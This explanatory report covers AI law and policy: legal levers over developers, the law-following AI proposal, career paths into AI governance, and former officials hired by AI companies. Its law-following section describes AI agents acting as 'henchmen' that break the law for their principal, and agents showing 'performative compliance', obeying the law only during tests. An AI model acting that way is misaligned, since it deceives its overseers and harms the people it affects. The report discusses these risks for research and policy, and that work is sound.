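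Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals in the United States. Most large developers have foreign customers and staff, so a licence requirement could delay a release. Commerce used these controls on a frontier model in the summer of 2026. But they don't directly stop a company from selling to Americans, and they generally don't apply to information that is already public, so they would be of little use once a model's weights were online.

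Emergency law is a poorer fit. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions that involve foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It wouldn't easily apply to an American company that refused to let the US government test a model. The Defense Production Act is more promising, because President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in 2025. Congress renews the act for limited periods, so a lawyer would have to check that it was still in force.

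Procurement law gives an agency influence as a customer. The Pentagon could refuse to buy a model unless the developer agreed to testing, which would work well, but only on companies that wanted the contract.

The agency in this example could therefore put a lot of pressure on the developer but probably couldn't order the test. A former government lawyer who had handled export licences or contracts would be well placed to judge how much pressure a court would allow.

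### Whether AI agents should have legal duties

A human employee told by an official to read a journalist's private email without a warrant might refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI agent trained only to be loyal may comply. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) calls this kind of agent an "AI henchman". It serves its principal, the person it works for, and breaks the law when that helps the principal and is unlikely to have consequences.

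O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights, and require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders. The agents would have to obey the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, though not necessarily every minor rule, and the law might let them take some legal risks.

The proposal is strongest for government work, where officials are often immune from lawsuits, so the threat of damages is a weak deterrent. Anyone who wanted to use an AI agent there might first have to show that it follows the law. O'Keefe and colleagues also think law is a more legitimate guide for AI than a company's own idea of good values, because democratic institutions made it.

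In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts the legal half of the proposal. Spanish investment funds, for instance, aren't legal persons, but they hold their own assets and regulators can fine them. The technical half is more doubtful. An agent that follows only the letter of the law may look for loopholes. One that follows its spirit has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the arguments about values that the proposal was supposed to avoid. An agent might also obey the law only during tests, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance".

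O'Keefe and colleagues concede that agents won't follow the law by default, so their proposal gives developers a goal but no reliable way to reach it. Kolt and colleagues similarly treat legal compliance as a minimum that other safety work has to supplement. They add that somebody must decide which country's law an agent should follow when its developer, servers and user are in different countries. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the further problem that much more capable AI agents may come to make and enforce laws, and a duty to obey the law is a weak limit on an agent that can change it.

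More than forty scholars, mostly from law and computer science, discussed the proposal at the University of Cambridge on 6–8 August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussions, which reached no general consensus. Some participants thought liability would be enough to control private companies. Others replied that insurers would pay the claims, and that insurance against cyberattacks doesn't seem to have made companies more secure. Few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

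Participants also worried about perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they support, such as speed limits. Legislators may also have written some rules expecting officials to apply them only occasionally. Another worry was that giving agents legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that built them. Some thought the proposal should go further, because fairly deciding whether an agent broke the law might require giving it a lawyer and a right of appeal.

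Since many crimes require intent, participants in one session discussed how a court could tell what an AI agent intended. Most favoured attributing to the agent whatever mental state best explained its behaviour. They were evenly divided on whether to treat humans the same way.

The session on the laws of war discussed a problem familiar to military lawyers. An autonomous weapon with loose rules may kill civilians, while one with rules that are too strict may refuse to fire on a lawful target and leave friendly troops exposed. The laws of war mostly regulate how armies use weapons rather than how engineers design them, so law-following AI would depart from that approach. A retired military lawyer could contribute to this debate immediately.

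### Where lawyers can work

LawAI is probably the most natural first stop for a lawyer who wants to work on these questions full time. It grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025 and spent $5.1 million, mostly on pay. Its programmes suit people at different stages:

| LawAI programme | Intended for | What it offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US fellowship | Students, practising lawyers and academics with US legal experience | $2,000 a week, plus $10,000 for moving to Washington |
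| EU law fellowship | The same groups, with EU legal experience | £1,000 a week, plus £7,000 for moving to Cambridge |
| Legal Frontiers fellowship | Researchers on longer-term questions, including some non-lawyers | $1,800 a week in the US, £1,000 in the UK or EU; mostly remote |
| Summer Institute on Law and AI | Students, professionals and academics exploring the field | Five days in Virginia |
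| Cambridge Forum on Law and AI | The same groups, interested in EU law | Four days in Cambridge |

The 2026 summer fellowship ran for ten weeks, so a lawyer who moved to Washington would have received $30,000 in total. LawAI may pay more to people with exceptional experience. The two short events and the Cambridge workshop together had more than 200 participants in 2025. A practising lawyer could attend one of these without giving up any clients.

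Competition for the fellowships is severe. LawAI received 6,089 applications in 2025, up from 638 the year before. It expected to grow by half in 2026, to about 42 staff, so nearly all of those applicants would have to find work elsewhere. Two former LawAI research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and two more and a former summer fellow had accepted offers to join in 2026. LawAI's *Winter Research Fellowship (US Law & Policy)* says that earlier fellows went to the US Commerce Department. LawAI doesn't report what proportion of its fellows stay in the field.

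Some fellows had already practised law. Alexandra Jumper worked in the State Department's legal office and at a law firm before the fellowship, then joined LawAI's staff and helped write the report on emergency hiring. Janna Tay, who co-wrote *Law-Following AI*, also came from private practice.

Law schools let academics work on AI risk without changing employers. Weil is a professor and also a non-resident fellow at LawAI, and Frazier holds a fellowship in AI innovation and law in Texas. Law schools also offer an easy introduction to AI risk. For example, student groups on AI safety and AI law helped sponsor Weil's Berkman Klein Center talk at Harvard, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

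Advocacy groups need lawyers who can write model bills or, like those at EPIC, sue the government. AI companies need lawyers to work out what their safety commitments and the new state laws require. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who worked on the survey by Kolt and colleagues, has moved to Anthropic. Company lawyers can learn facts about unreleased models that outside scholars never see, but they owe loyalty to the company and usually can't publish what they learn.

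### Practising lawyers and scholars

Weil describes how practising lawyers and scholars can help each other change the law. Scholars write articles in favour of a new rule, and litigators cite them when they ask a judge to adopt it. Either group can also take the idea to state legislators, as Weil has done.

A litigator can get a court to rule on a legal question by representing a real client, but must put that client's interests first. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a family alleged that a chatbot had caused a teenager's suicide. In 2025, a federal court refused to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage and let the lawsuit continue. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases. A settlement may be the best result for a grieving family, but it leaves no final ruling that later victims can use.

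Scholars have no client to satisfy and can spend years on a single question. Ramakrishnan's article is nearly 90 pages long and compares several kinds of liability in detail. But academic publishing is slow. Weil was discussing his liability proposal in public by April 2024, and the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish his article on it in 2027. Legislators can read drafts online long before then, but a scholar who wants to influence a bill may do better to send its sponsor a two-page memo.

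### Forecasts, new harms and small probabilities

Legal training teaches people to reason from past cases, but AI may soon cause harms with no close precedent. Lawyers also aren't trained to predict what AI systems will be able to do in three years. LawAI's answer is "radical optionality", which means giving governments the information and powers to respond to several possible futures. This avoids relying on one forecast, but it gives officials more discretion, which they could misuse.

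Even a well-argued lawsuit can be hard to win when the harm is unprecedented. A negligence claim generally requires the injury to have been foreseeable. People can foresee that a badly aligned AI system might do damage, but probably not that it would do so by falsifying a water company's maintenance records, for example. The victim's chances therefore depend on how broadly the court describes the danger. Courts do sometimes adapt, as when victims couldn't tell which company had made the drug that injured them and some courts divided the damages among manufacturers by market share.

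Low-probability catastrophe is the hardest of these problems for existing law to handle. In almost every US state, nobody can sue for the value a dead person's life had to that person. Weil points out that if AI killed everyone quickly and painlessly, existing rules would imply zero damages, though he doesn't expect a court to accept this absurd result.

Weil proposes charging developers for a catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose a model causes $5 million of damage, and its developer should have known that releasing it also carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. That is ten expected deaths. At $10 million per death, roughly the figure US regulators use, the developer would owe another $100 million in punitive damages. Weil's full formula also accounts for how much preventing the actual accident would have reduced the larger risk.

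The size of the punitive damages depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the damages would be $1 billion. Weil hopes technical researchers can narrow these estimates, for example by testing models for dangerous capabilities. He thinks courts are unlikely to adopt the idea themselves, because they normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. State legislatures could change that rule, but they have almost always used tort reform to make suing harder. Weil is more hopeful about AI legislation because politicians frightened enough to consider banning large training runs may see liability as a moderate alternative.

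## Why experienced candidates often fail to make the move

Lawyers can often bring an existing legal question to AI risk work, but most other experienced professionals have to work out what they could contribute and who would pay them for it. Some give up before they find out, though nobody has measured how many. The evidence comes mainly from AI safety nonprofits and the groups that advise their applicants, so it applies less well to jobs in government or at AI companies.

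### From first interest to job offer

A candidate might be a diplomat with fifteen years' service who became worried about AI after the Mythos announcement and wants to join a think tank. They earn $160,000, have two children and have never met anyone who works on AI risk.

An experienced candidate's first application might propose research on AI-generated election propaganda. That is a serious problem, but a think tank working to prevent loss of control of AI will probably decide that the applicant has misunderstood its work. The mistake seems to be common. Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in September 2026 for experienced professionals considering AI safety, received more than 700 applications. In *Lateral Workshop applications*, Jacob Brinton, one of the organisers, attributes most of the unsuccessful ones to people who hadn't absorbed the field's priorities. The organisers interviewed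 nearly everyone who could state those priorities clearly. Brinton doesn't think they take very long to learn, but guesses that people pick them up gradually from many sources, and a diplomat on a busy posting may not know which ones to read.

*Why experienced professionals fail to land high impact roles* (2025) calls this missing knowledge "context". It describes a highly skilled newcomer who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, was rejected in the first round and couldn't see why. Shortly afterwards, the newcomer went to an effective altruism conference, apparently learned from people there what the job advertisement hadn't explained, and said, "Oh, I get it now."

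Another problem is that the diplomat knows ambassadors, but not the people who hire for think tanks. Employers fill 30 to 50 percent of paid roles without an ordinary open competition, according to a guess in the same article. Successif, which gives free career advice to mid-career and senior people, describes in *Challenges from career transitions* one client who talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable role, though other clients needed only a few. At two conversations a week, talking to 100 people would take the diplomat almost a year.

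Studying takes time too. BlueDot's introductory course lasts 30 hours, which someone with a full-time job could spread over ten weeks. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers treat the course as a strong signal of motivation, though BlueDot has an obvious interest in saying so. The next step, a fellowship, is much harder to combine with a job. It typically lasts three months full-time, so the diplomat would have to resign or obtain unpaid leave, with no guarantee of a job afterwards. A recent graduate would give up very little to take the same fellowship.

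Pay may put the diplomat off as well. BlueDot describes the employers as small organisations with fewer than 50 staff, whose salaries can't compete with those of big technology companies. That comparison matters more to an engineer than to a civil servant. The diplomat may lose more by giving up a secure job and a pension.

If they apply anyway, one rejection may predict the next. Suppose ten think tanks each have a 10 percent chance of hiring the diplomat. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one offer is 65 percent. But if all ten look for the same fellowships and the same familiar referees, they will tend to make the same decision, and the chance could be little better than 10 percent. Lateral Workshop lists correlated rejections among the financial risks of changing careers, because someone who has resigned can't count on finding a job by applying widely. Ten refusals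 may all reflect one missing signal rather than ten separate judgements of the diplomat's ability, so a recommendation from someone the employers trust could improve the odds at every think tank at once.

### What 25 people told interviewers in 2026

The researchers who did the eight interviews about generalist jobs did 25 more in 2026, with 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to join AI safety work and seven organisation leaders or recruitment specialists. The professionals came from government, policy, law, technology, consulting and other fields, and averaged 15 years' experience. Thirteen people called the move the most complicated career change they had ever attempted.

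Most of the professionals reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses, fellowships and conferences. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who didn't know about their earlier submission.

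Nine candidates said they didn't know which signals mattered to employers. Five of the interviewees involved in hiring partly confirmed this, describing screening questions that tested familiarity with the community more than professional skill. The questions covered which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had joined and whether they knew the vocabulary. A diplomat could care a great deal about AI risk and still answer such questions badly. The researchers' earlier interviews had suggested that hiring managers might mistake ignorance of the field for indifference to it.

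Seven professionals cited a lack of useful feedback after a rejection. Without feedback, candidates can't tell whether they lack a skill, described it badly or applied at the wrong time. Seven also reached a point where continuing no longer felt sustainable. Five had begun building projects of their own, such as consultancies, and three more were considering it, so failing to get a job didn't always mean leaving the field. Three had won transition grants or paid fellowships.

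These interviews are good evidence of the kinds of problems candidates face, but not of how common those problems are. Most of the professionals came forward after the researchers' first article, which was about the difficulty of getting in, and people who had found jobs easily had less reason to respond. The researchers, who were trying to enter the field themselves, didn't separate people who had succeeded from people who were still looking, and they couldn't check whether a given rejection was a mistake. Their counts may also understate how many interviewees shared a concern. If seven people raised the lack of feedback in an open conversation, the other 11 may have agreed but talked about something else.

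### Why employers hesitate

Employers mostly hire experienced people for jobs in which mistakes do serious harm. A weak director can drive out good staff and lose the trust of officials, which is worse than the poor memo a weak research assistant might write. Lateral Workshop's organisers warn that a poor leader can quickly ruin an organisation. Dismissing the director may not end the damage, because funders can take a dismissal as a sign of bad management.

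References do less than usual to reduce this risk, because the people MATS Research interviewed about hiring gave little weight to praise from people they didn't know. One said that "every professor says their students are brilliant". They relied most on having worked with a candidate directly, or on the word of a trusted colleague who had. A 30-year-old hiring manager who reads an ambassador's letter calling the diplomat outstanding has nothing to compare it with. So employers can want the diplomat's government experience but be unable to judge how good the diplomat is.

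The number of applications makes careful reading harder. One organisation in the 25 interviews received 670 applications for a single post. At 30 seconds each, a pace one interviewee described, a reviewer would finish in under six hours but would hardly have time to work out what a political counsellor does. At five minutes each, the job would take about 56 hours. Some applicants also use language models to produce CVs that match the advertisement suspiciously well, and one recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs. Even genuine experience can mislead recruiters. In one organisation's work trials, some candidates with impressive careers in operations did surprisingly badly.

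Kairos and Constellation report that advertisements for non-research jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the core requirements. Yet one hiring manager in the 25 interviews routinely found at least 20 people who looked qualified enough to advance. The manager was probably using a different standard. Kairos and Constellation's core requirements include commitment to the mission and knowledge of AI safety as well as general competence, so a highly competent outsider would not meet them.

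Managers say they have to choose between committed juniors and seniors who don't share the mission. The April 2026 review of hiring evidence reported the same choice for senior operations jobs, though only from anecdotes. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high impact roles* predicts that managers will prefer a less experienced insider for roles that need a lot of context, partly to avoid arguing with an older colleague about which risks matter most. Managers who do this assume older people are harder to persuade. That may be true on average, but it is a poor reason to reject a particular diplomat, who has probably spent years defending policies they argued against in private.

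Prejudice may also play a part. A public health professional with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former officials are too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI work. Another commenter had often encountered the assumption that older people are closed-minded. This commenter also thought that employers expected left-leaning politics, which could count against a retired officer with conservative views. A 50-year-old who had made the move disagreed about age and had found people open to new ideas. These are individual experiences, and nobody seems to have tested for bias, for instance by sending employers applications that differ only in the applicant's age.

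Employers bear only part of the harm from cautious hiring. A think tank that leaves a post empty for eight months avoids a bad hire, but governments lose eight months of advice from that post, and the diplomat who might have filled it may go back to working on trade. Lateral Workshop's organisers think that refusing to take chances on people may be sensible for each organisation and still bad for the field. One commenter with a background in financial services said that employers there accept occasional bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about empty posts. However, a bank can absorb a bad manager more easily than a nonprofit with ten staff.

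### Workshops, headhunting, grants and advisers

The organisers of Lateral Workshop tried to address several of these barriers in one weekend. According to Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton were running it as part of a three-month residency. It was scheduled for 11–13 September in Berkeley, with travel, meals and accommodation paid for. The programme combined talks, small discussions and private meetings with people from organisations such as Coefficient Giving, the UK AI Security Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Participants would also learn about typical salaries and grants, and have check-ins afterwards. A diplomat could attend by taking a day's leave. But applicants already needed a working knowledge of AI safety, so the workshop suited people who lacked contacts better than people who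 had just become interested.

The organisers don't appear to have published any results. Their evidence that workshops change careers is mostly testimonials from people who attended other events early in their careers. As with Horizon's finalists, the strong applicants the organisers turned away for lack of space could serve as a comparison group, though an imperfect one, because the organisers gave priority to people they thought they could help most.

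In headhunting, the field approaches the candidate first. The organisers of an event called Praxis used competition results to identify the best debaters of the past decade and invited them directly. The debaters did some reading and spent two days hearing from people in the field, and the organisers then helped those who were interested with applications. The debaters didn't have to know the field's priorities in advance or find a referee. One sceptic worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to adopt a bad strategy.

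Headhunting would be harder to use on diplomats. Debating competitions publish rankings, but a diplomat's best work may be classified, or a minister may have taken the credit for it. A recruiter would have to ask other negotiators who was good, which again favours people with the right contacts. Headhunting also does nothing about low pay or jobs that require moving to another city, as a supporter of the idea acknowledged.

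Transition grants can replace lost salary during a career change. Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* gave the example of an experienced management consultant who wants three months to explore new work and apply for jobs. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* offers $20,000 to $200,000 for a full-time move into AI safety or biosecurity, and usually decides in about two weeks, so the diplomat could find out whether they had the money before resigning. By late 2026 BlueDot had awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. That amount would replace the diplomat's salary for less than five months, although a $200,000 grant would last 15.

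BlueDot doesn't allow grant recipients to keep even a part-time job, so they still have to resign, though the grant makes this affordable. It also wants evidence that they are "already moving" towards the field. BlueDot gives no figures for how many recipients found jobs. LISA's *Saturday AI Safety Studio* lets mid-career people test their fit without resigning, through meetups and co-working sessions where they work on real problems with people already in the field.

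Only career advisers have much of a record to examine. Successif has held more than 400 sessions with over 200 people and says certain practices helped a majority of them succeed, but it doesn't report how many changed jobs. One client volunteered for four organisations, none of which had advertised for help, and eventually joined an AI organisation's advisory board.

High Impact Professionals' *Applications Open for HIP's Impact Accelerator Program* reports that 79 of the 359 people in the first seven rounds of the group's free six-week programme, or 22 percent, moved into what the group calls high-impact careers. These include jobs in global health and companies founded to earn money for charity, so the figure for AI governance must be lower. The group also estimates that it supported more than 50 career changes in 2025 with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff. It removed a few earlier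 cases that hadn't worked out, which makes its figures more believable. But people who sign up for such a programme already want to change careers, and some would have done so without it.

One interviewee suggested a shared test modelled on the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government scheme in which graduates took one national assessment that every federal agency recognised. This would save applicants from repeating similar exercises and help employers compare a diplomat with a former university organiser. But it would also make rejections even more correlated, because someone who failed the test on a bad day would be rejected by every employer that used it.

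### Whether the difficulty selects for commitment

Some people think the field shouldn't make entry too easy. Employers can't see commitment directly, and they have more reason to look at what candidates have given up now that a language model can write a passionate cover letter. One commenter on the headhunting proposal called such filters underrated and warned against removing barriers without understanding what they do. Lateral Workshop used a mild version of this filter. Brinton advises applicants to mention "costly signals of commitment", such as organising a Saturday reading group or taking time off work to study.

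A supporter of headhunting answered that leaving a respected, well-paid career is already a demanding test, because people who don't care about AI risk will stay where they are. This is convincing for the diplomat, who has a secure post to lose, but less so for an official who lost their job in the recent federal cuts and may be applying mainly for the salary.

A demanding test of commitment works only if it deters uncommitted people more than committed ones. Three months without pay would cost the diplomat $40,000, but a graduate with no other offers would lose almost nothing. If both refuse an unpaid fellowship, the graduate's refusal is stronger evidence of low motivation, because the diplomat may have refused only because they have a mortgage to pay. The commenter who defended filters conceded that family obligations would stop some people however committed they were. People with good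 alternatives may also give up first, and they are often the ones employers most want to hire.

Other obstacles don't usefully test commitment. Candidates can't learn from a rejection that comes without an explanation, and a work test doesn't help the employer if the final interviewer hasn't seen it. *Does EA recruitment overly focus on skills* proposes assessing attitudes directly in the first round, which should let in more people who have the right motivation but lack context. An interviewer could ask the diplomat which risk they would work on if nobody praised them for it, and what would change their mind. Candidates can rehearse their answers, so employers might still want to see some unpaid effort, but a few Saturdays of work would show motivation while asking far less of candidates than resigning from their jobs.

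Some staff are headhunted, while others get in after months of unpaid effort. Employers could find out whether the harder route selects better people by comparing how long each group stays and how well it performs. No organisation seems to have published such a comparison.

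## What AI companies hire former officials to do

An AI company that wants a senior official can create a job for them. Dan Driscoll left office as Secretary of the Army in September 2026, and two months later OpenAI announced a new role for him, Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization. People at this level avoid most of the obstacles that a mid-career diplomat faces at a think tank. Whether they reduce the risks of AI depends largely on which job they get. Some oversee the company as board members, while others analyse risks, guard against spies, deal with lawmakers or help sell AI to governments.

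The same experience can qualify someone for all of these jobs. Someone who spent twenty years at the NSA knows how foreign intelligence services break into networks. They could use that knowledge on a company's security team to protect model weights from theft, or on its sales team to persuade their old agency to buy the model. The sale's effect on risk depends on what the agency does with the model and what it would have bought instead.

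This table sorts people by what seems to be their main duty, because many posts combine functions. It gives only examples, so a dash doesn't mean the company has nobody in that function.

| Company | Oversight | Analysis or internal safety and security | Government relations | Government customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Paul Nakasone, Paul Christiano | Dean Ball, Aristedes Mahairas | Ann O'Leary, Jessica Schumer | Katrina Mulligan, George Osborne, Dan Driscoll |
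| Anthropic | Richard Fontaine, Chris Liddell | James Baker | – | Joel Meyer |
| Meta | – | Steven Schram | Molly Montgomery, Alicia Romano | – |
| Palantir | – | – | – | Jared Lang |

### Boards and trusts

Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. According to Peters in *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board*, he also joined its safety committee, which chief executive Sam Altman led at the time. Nakasone knew a great deal about what foreign spies can steal, but a committee led by Altman was badly placed to overrule him.

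By September 2026, Zico Kolter chaired the committee, which oversees the for-profit company's safety practices on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Paul Christiano joined the committee that month. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later tested companies' models for the Commerce Department. The Foundation put him on its own board but made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is unusual among these appointees because he understands both how the models work and how a government agency tests them.

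Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, selects members of the company's board and advises its leaders on risks and benefits. One trustee is Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security and has worked at the State Department and the National Security Council. Anthropic states that trustees have no financial stake in the company, so Fontaine would not profit directly if it won a Pentagon contract. Choosing directors is a slow way to influence a particular decision, such as whether to release a model.

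Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, praised his experience in governance and technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). Directors help run a business as well as restrain it, and a former Trump aide may also be useful to Anthropic, which was on poor terms with the administration.

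### Risk analysis and internal security

Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a new team, Strategic Futures. The team studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and the relationship between AI companies, governments and society. Ball reports to the chief strategy officer, according to Dina's *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (2026). He expected to help shape OpenAI's internal governance and its policy on frontier AI, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

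Internal governance could reduce risk a lot if it determines, for example, who is allowed to stop a training run. But no one has to follow advice given to a strategy office. If OpenAI followed one of Ball's recommendations even though doing so delayed a product or lost the company money, that would be good evidence of Ball's influence.

James Baker's job at Anthropic is the clearest case of a security veteran hired to think about risk. Baker led the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's long-range research office, from 2015 until the Trump administration temporarily closed it in 2025. As Anthropic's "strategist-in-residence", he leads analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China. In Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic*, Baker said that people spend too little time on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve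 themselves far faster than their makers expected. He also said he had come to work on several questions, including the long-term survival of present institutions.

Baker also holds posts at the Council on Foreign Relations, the Hoover Institution and RAND, according to the council's *Jim Baker*. These posts can bring his ideas about AI to people who would never read a company report. He also writes about rivalry with China for an independent institution while working for Anthropic, which lobbies on chip exports to China. The council discloses his connection to Anthropic, so readers can take it into account.

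Other recruits protect the companies from spies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has been its head of corporate security since August 2025. Anthropic has recruited from intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which describes Financial Times reporting.

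Protecting models from foreign theft benefits the public as well as the company, but it may also expose whistleblowers. Software that flags when an engineer copies unusual files may catch a spy or an employee collecting evidence of a safety problem for a regulator. A former counter-intelligence officer knows how to detect both, and the company has to decide whether to protect the whistleblower.

In August 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council, whose members include the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Constantin describes the council alongside the company's defences against spying, but a former senator's main expertise is Congress, and such a council could just as easily advise on winning government customers. Anthropic has also recruited from outside the security agencies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme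 Court justice, joined in 2026, and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak is an adviser, a title that can cover many kinds of work.

### Government relations

OpenAI's policy staff have ties to both parties. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, was chief of staff to California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI expands DC numbers as they expect friendlier reception by Trump administration* reports that Matt Rimkunas and Meghan Dorn previously worked for the Republican senator Lindsey Graham. OpenAI expanded the team again in September 2026 as members of both parties pressed for regulation across the country, according to Curi's *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

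Former officials are most valuable to AI companies while their contacts are in power. OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and daughter of Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, to lead its government outreach. Other technology companies were making similar appointments because a Democratic House could mean investigations and subpoenas, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer’s daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks*.

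A former official's contacts can be a liability when the other party is in power. Anthropic hired several former Biden staffers in 2025, which annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI. That June it nearly hired a Republican for its top government relations job, then called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck instead, according to Varnham O'Regan in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*.

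A lobbyist's effect on risk depends on which policies the company supports. Anthropic opposed a proposed ban on state AI regulation, whereas OpenAI has pushed for federal law to override state laws, according to the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). Two equally skilled former Senate aides could therefore work against each other if one worked for Anthropic and the other for OpenAI. Anthropic reported spending $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than OpenAI's $2.22 million.

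### Governments as customers

OpenAI's description of Driscoll's job could fit an adviser or a salesman. He is to advise on how AI can strengthen national security and cyber defence, focusing particularly on American allies, and to help OpenAI's teams understand what security institutions need. In *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Gwanhoo Lee, a professor of information technology at American University, saw the appointment as part of a trend of hiring senior officials to strengthen the company's business with government. Altman spoke of spreading "the adoption of democratic AI", which would generally also mean more customers.

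Suppose an allied army wants a model to help choose targets, and Driscoll knows from experience that tired officers would approve its suggestions without checking them. He would reduce risk by persuading OpenAI to refuse, or to demand safeguards the army found inconvenient. He would earn the company more by helping the army write a requirement that the existing model already met. Both tasks fall within his job description, so we can't tell from it which function he serves. It would help to know whether OpenAI judges his work by sales and whether he can block a deal.

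Some of these jobs involve working with customers. Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Pentagon official, heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force and now leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Jared Lang moved from the same department to a job as a deployment strategist at Palantir, a large government contractor. A deployment job can still affect safety, because the person who installs a system in an agency often influences how much autonomy it has.

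George Osborne, a former British chancellor, runs OpenAI for Countries, which works with governments on data centres and other AI infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). Peers reports in *OpenAI Lands Its British Politician* that he also helps governments set standards for safety and cybersecurity. A government that buys computing capacity from a company would be wise not to rely on that company alone for advice on safety standards.

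### A count of former Biden officials

In August 2026, the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors links between business and government, published *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*. The list started with 98 people and passed 100 within about a week. It covers people who held senior executive branch posts under Biden, whether or not they were political appointees, and who now work for an AI company or sit on its board. The researchers judged seniority by people's titles and the scope of their work, then checked careers against professional biographies and government records.

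The definition of an AI company includes developers, chipmakers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients, and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI. OpenAI had 22 of the officials, Anthropic 14, Meta nine and Palantir three. Together, these four companies account for 48 people, less than half of the list. The group hasn't published separate totals for Google, Microsoft or xAI. Since Meta ranks third, each of them can have at most nine people on the list, though the searches may have missed some.

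The count also gives very different jobs equal weight. Steven Schram and Molly Montgomery both moved from the State Department to Meta, but Schram manages a child safety project and Montgomery became a director of public policy. The 100 people counted are also a small share of those who could have moved. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts, so even if everyone on the list had been a political appointee, they would equal about 2.5 percent of that number.

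The researchers want a future Democratic administration to keep these people out of senior positions, especially in AI policy and procurement. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website, describes the group as a project of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a left-of-centre think tank. The group's political aim doesn't make the names wrong, and it invites corrections, but the aim helps explain why the list covers only Democrats' appointees. The list leaves out Ball, Driscoll and Liddell, who all worked for Trump, so the figures can't show which party's officials the companies prefer.

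### The critics and the companies' reply

The Revolving Door Project argues that companies facing lawsuits, regulation and large government contracts benefit greatly from hiring people who know how agencies handle these matters. For example, OpenAI hired two officials from the Commerce Department office that subsidised chip factories. Morgan Dwyer had directed the development of its $39 billion investment portfolio, and Benjamin Schwartz had led its national security division. Former officials like these may also return to power under the next Democratic president, still on friendly terms with the AI company that employed them.

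The evidence shows that the companies have a motive and an opportunity to influence rules and contracts through hiring, but it doesn't include a case where a hire changed one. Such influence would be hard to find even if it were common, because it might consist of one phone call. The list also doesn't cover the effect that the prospect of a job has on current officials. An official who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason not to annoy it while still in government, even if OpenAI never makes an offer.

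The companies say they need people who understand security. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology "as a matter of national importance". Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. These are serious threats, and former FBI and CIA officers are among the few people with experience handling them.

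This reply is a good defence of recruiting Mahairas and the investigators at Anthropic, and a partial defence of recruiting Nakasone. It does much less to explain why OpenAI needs a former chief of staff to a governor. For Driscoll, the company could argue that armed forces will use AI anyway and that someone who has run an army can help them use it properly. This is plausible, but critics would be more likely to believe it if companies gave some of these recruits the power to turn down a contract.

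### What government and nonprofits lose

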